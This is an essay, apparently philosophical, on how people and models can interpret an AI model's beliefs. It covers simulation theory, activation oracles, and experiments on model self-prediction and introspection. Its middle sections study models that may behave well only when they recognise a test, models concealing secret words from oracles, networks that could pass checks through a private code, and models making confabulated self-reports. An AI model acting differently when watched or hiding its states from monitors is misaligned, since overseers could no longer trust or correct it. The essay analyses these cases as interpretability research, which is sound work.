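Kuhn and his colleagues trained a program to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. They gave a copy of it recordings of another agent, which had learned to reach the lower left edge, along with a decoy that moved at random. For each possible action, the copy predicted the next state of the grid and weighted that prediction by how much the agent it was modelling would value the result. It compared the weighted mixture with what happened next and adjusted its network, with a penalty for moving far from its original settings. Over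 five runs, the adjusted program learned to reach the edge far better than a random walker and nearly as well as the agent it had watched. So a simulator can begin with a goal quite unlike its target's and still recover the target's behaviour. However, they used a simulator with the same structure as the target and didn't test what happens when the two are built differently, which is the usual case when a person interprets a machine.

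Other recent systems use the vocabulary of simulation more loosely. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) cites Goldman as an inspiration, but a separate module in its agents predicts another agent's actions from their past interactions. That is closer to theory-theory, since the module learns regularities about the other agent instead of rerunning its own agent's planning. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes as a design principle that an agent should simulate others with its own thinking when it has no evidence about them, which is Goldman's default rule.

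A language model that writes lines for a ship's surgeon of 1750 differs from the self-modelling agent on the grid, although one set of weights produces every character's words. The agent on the grid arrives at a goal, assigns it to another player, and then acts on that information in its own role, whereas the language model only has to produce the surgeon's next word. It could do that by reasoning from pretended premises about bad air or by relying on what it has learned about how such people write, and the finished line looks the same either way. A closer parallel would be a model that works out where the surgeon would send a feverish sailor and then uses that conclusion to decide what to say to the surgeon in its own role.

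### A model that describes another model's activity

Sparse auto-encoders can have millions of units, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have trained language models to interpret them. *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, criticises this work for being narrow, and makes the same criticism of a model that describes what another model believes about its user. Karvonen and his colleagues wanted a model that could answer any question about another network's activity.

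An *activation oracle* is a copy of the network the target was built from, with some additional training. An engineer records the target's activity at one layer, feeds it into the first layer of the oracle, and types a question. The additional training uses examples with known answers. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), these include questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the surrounding text. One oracle needed about a million such examples.

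The procedure resembles Goldman's introspective stage, except that the oracle classifies a state of another network. It can do so because it shares the target's structure, and it doesn't first have to report its own beliefs.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to investigate whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The experimenters take activity from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target. They ask the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and then repeat the question with the options reversed. Suppose the activity favours "evaluation" by 0.4 on the oracle's scale, but the oracle also favours whichever option comes last by 1. "Evaluation" then trails by 0.6 in the original order and leads by 1.4 in the reversed order. The average is 0.4, so the bias cancels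 out.

### Understanding what model B says

The target is model A and the oracle is model B. The engineer reads B's output, "Model A believes that it is in deployment". On a reconstructed version of the regress objection, this output seems to need interpreting as much as A's did, because B is a neural network too. The engineer could feed B's activity to a model C, which might output "Model B means that model A believes it is in deployment". But then she would need a model D to interpret C.

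If she couldn't understand B's sentence, she couldn't understand C's either, since both are in English. She has to understand some sentence by being able to use it, as Wittgenstein argued about rules, and that sentence could be B's. To understand it, she needs the concept of belief and the word "deployment", but she doesn't need an opinion about her own attitudes. It also doesn't matter much whether B means anything by its words. Passengers can learn from a recorded announcement that the doors are closing, even though the recording has no intentions.

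She can't assume that B outputs "believes" in the cases where she would. B learned from questions about instructions and surrounding text, so it may have become good at detecting what A has been reading. A prompt that sounds like an exam will leave traces in A's activity even if it doesn't change what A does. B might then output "evaluation" because the prompt resembles a test, rather than because A takes it for one. C wouldn't help, because even an accurate report of what B represents could leave the engineer knowing no more about A.

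More training isn't a reliable remedy. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes experiments with models that conceal a secret word. Further training on the activity of such models could leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts, although one would expect it to become a better specialist. The paper also mentions *natural language autoencoders*, which pair a network that puts activity into words with another that turns the words back into activity. The original activity can then be compared with the reconstruction, a check that doesn't depend on a reader. But the two networks could pass this check by using a private code in which "it is raining" stood for something other than rain. An English speaker has to compare the words with what A does to find out whether they have their English meaning.

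### Testing the description by intervening

The engineer can make that comparison by changing A's activity herself. Suppose A usually gives sources for its claims during tests and leaves them out otherwise. She finds the pattern of activity that leads B to answer "evaluation" and adds it while A is working on an ordinary request. A then starts giving sources. This shows that what B detects affects A's behaviour, and she learned this from A's answers, without consulting C.

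However, one action fits many combinations of belief and desire, as in the example of Karl's umbrella. The pattern might be A's belief that it is being tested, or a tendency to give sources whatever the occasion. To separate the two, she can tell A that this year's tests deduct marks for every source, and then add the pattern again. A should now leave the sources out if the pattern is the belief and A aims to score well, but should keep giving them if it is the tendency.

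Intervening therefore ends the series of interpreters, because the last step is to observe what A does. But the engineer still has to interpret what she observes, by assuming that A wants good marks and that beliefs and desires together lead to action. Further experiments can test whether A wants good marks, but only by relying on other assumptions. She is in the position that Lewis and the theory-theorists described for Karl's interpreter, with the advantage that she can alter A's internal states and run the experiment again. She still doesn't need to say what she herself believes.

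### Models that predict their own answers

Asking A directly would be quicker if its answers about itself were reliable. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model has *privileged access* to facts about itself, meaning a way of learning them that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as a human example, because you can tell you are hungry without watching yourself eat.

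Binder and his colleagues asked models hypothetical questions about their own answers, such as whether they would continue the series 1, 4, 6 with an even number, or what the second character of their reply to some prompt would be. The experimenters then gave the models each prompt separately and compared the replies with the predictions. Without special training, the models did no better than they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

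The experimenters also trained a second model to predict the first from the same facts. If a model learned to predict itself only from examples, the second model should have done equally well. But Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. When the experimenters changed a model's behaviour by further training, without telling it about the change, its predictions followed its new behaviour. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on longer tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

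Binder and his colleagues find *self-simulation* a natural explanation. The model works out internally what it would answer and then checks whether that answer is even. This is much like an ascent routine. If this explanation is right, the model makes a correct claim about itself by *using* the abilities it is describing, which an outsider can't do, so premise (2) of the regress objection is false of the model. But most of these claims are about characters and numbers, so they reveal little about whether a model can identify its attitudes.

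A model may also have and use knowledge that it can't report well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises an experiment from *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. However, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports, from a new set of tests, that leading models have privileged access to their own policies and acquire it in ordinary training. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed.

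### The temperature dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes that a model introspects when it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the description.

Comșa and Shanahan apply this to two cases. In the first, Google's model Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it claimed included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have done that, and they think it was probably imitating what human writers say. The second case concerned *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Gemini had no direct access to the setting, but was asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether the temperature was high or low.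 At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and concluded from this plain sentence that the temperature was low. At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and love "hidden in quivering scents", and concluded that the temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the report. They compare it to accounts on which people understand themselves by applying their theory of other minds to their own behaviour.

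Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake, you can report your fever correctly without introspecting. They would require introspection to use a process more reliable than any available to an outsider with the same amount of computation or less.

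They then repeated the experiment with four newer models, asking for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a further comparison, models judging their own sentences did no better than other models judging the same sentences, and neither did better than chance.

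Temperature is not an attitude, but the result illustrates that a model can make definite claims about itself without good grounds, and so without knowing that they are true. The result also comes close to the first half of premise (2), because each model judged itself exactly as an outsider would. There was still no regress, because the judgement started from a sentence on the page, just as Ryle's John Doe starts from what he sees himself do.

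### Injected concepts

A model's self-report is easier to check if researchers already know what state the model is in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore put a known state into the model. He recorded the activity of Anthropic's Claude models as they read a request to talk about a certain word, and subtracted their average activity for other words. In an unrelated conversation, he told a model that researchers could inject "thoughts", asked whether it noticed one, and added the difference to its activity.

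At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported the injection before writing the word, so it can't have inferred it from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But failures were far more common than successes. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

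These trials concern concepts, and a model can have *ocean* active without believing or wanting anything. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing an attitude, because it asks about intention. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, the model said the word was intentional. The intention it attributed to itself therefore depended on its internal state, as introspection requires, but the attribution was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

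Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such reports involve any representation of the model's own states. They draw a comparison with programming, where every program uses the values in its memory, but only some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. This is the distinction between using a state and self-attributing it. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the total activity passed a threshold, and it would detect many injections without representing anything as a thought.

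They tested this by adding trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both detected real injections in Lindsey's kind of test, also reported injections on many of the new trials. When "the text was manipulated" was offered as an answer, the models couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. They may therefore have been detecting only that something was unusual.

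Singh and his colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they accept that a system might monitor its states without knowing where those states came from. Detecting that something is unusual also doesn't explain how the Claude models named the right word. So the result weakens the case for introspection in these open models without showing that models in general lack it.

Their other retest concerned belief more directly. Earlier researchers had given models prompts that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as evidence that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly each model's activity favoured the learned answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 per cent, which suggested some awareness of how firmly they held their beliefs.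 Singh and his colleagues then trained a simple classifier that received only a basic encoding of the two names, "France" and "Rome". It scored 50 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma. Since the classifier did at least as well as the models without the full prompt or any data on their activity, the original scores are no evidence that the models knew their own beliefs.

### When the witness and the interpreter disagree

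If the engineer asks model A whether its report about itself is accurate, she gets another report, which she has just as much reason to check. The regress continues as long as she relies on reports alone. Lindsey's method avoids it, but only for states that an experimenter has injected. Nobody injected A's ordinary beliefs, so she needs another kind of evidence for those.

She could compare A's report with B's description. If A writes "I think this is a real request" and B outputs "evaluation", A may be misreporting its state, or B may be reacting to the style of the prompt. Asking either again won't show which is happening. If they agree, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because B began as a copy of the network that A was built from, and both may be responding to the same words in the prompt. In either case, a better test is to change the activity that B is reading and see whether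 A starts to behave as it does in tests.
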